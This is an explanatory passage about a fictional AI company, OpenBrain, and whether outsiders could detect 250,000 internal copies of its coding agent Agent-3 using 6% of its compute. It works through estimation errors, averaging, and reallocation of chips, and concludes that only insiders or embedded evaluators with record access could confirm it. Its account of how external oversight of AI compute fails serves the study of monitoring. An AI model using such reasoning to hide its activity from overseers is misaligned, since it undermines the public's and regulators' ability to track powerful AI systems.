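In 2026 the fictional company OpenBrain takes in $35 billion and spends $40 billion on computing. An analyst could tell that revenue didn't cover the computing costs, but the same would be true of any company investing heavily in growth. A secret project using 6% of that computing would cost $2.4 billion a year, but accounts that listed only total computing costs would not show it separately.

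### Whether an outsider could see 250,000 copies

In June 2027, OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing power to run the 250,000 copies of Agent-3 that write its code. Outsiders would most want to know about this activity.

Suppose OpenBrain has 100 units of computing power and the copies use 6 of them. A careful observer could estimate the total from satellite photographs, chip sales and electricity use, but might be off by 20% either way. The observer therefore could not tell 100 units from the 94 that OpenBrain would need without the copies. A 20-unit error could hide more than 830,000 copies.

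The observer could try to improve the estimate. If 20 units is the typical error, it would have to fall to about 3 before a difference of 6 stood out clearly. Averaging independent estimates reduces the typical error by the square root of their number, so this would take about 44 of them:

(20 / 3)² ≈ 44

In practice, 44 analysts would not be enough, because most would rely on the same photographs and sales figures and so make many of the same mistakes.

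Even a perfect estimate of the total might not help. OpenBrain could run the copies without buying new chips by moving 6 units from serving customers or training another model, and the total would stay at 100. Electricity use might hardly change either, since the chips were already busy.

The observer could instead estimate how much computing power customers use and subtract it from the total. If customers used 40 of 100 units, 60 would remain for internal work. But OpenBrain uses 25 units for experiments and a large share for training and producing data, as any leading AI company might. The observer could not tell from the 60 units that 6 of them were running automated programmers.

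These estimates still help identify which companies are large enough to run such a workforce. Confirming that a company is doing so requires access to its records of what the chips are running. An engineer who manages the data centres, or an embedded evaluator with the right access, could find the 6% directly in those records.
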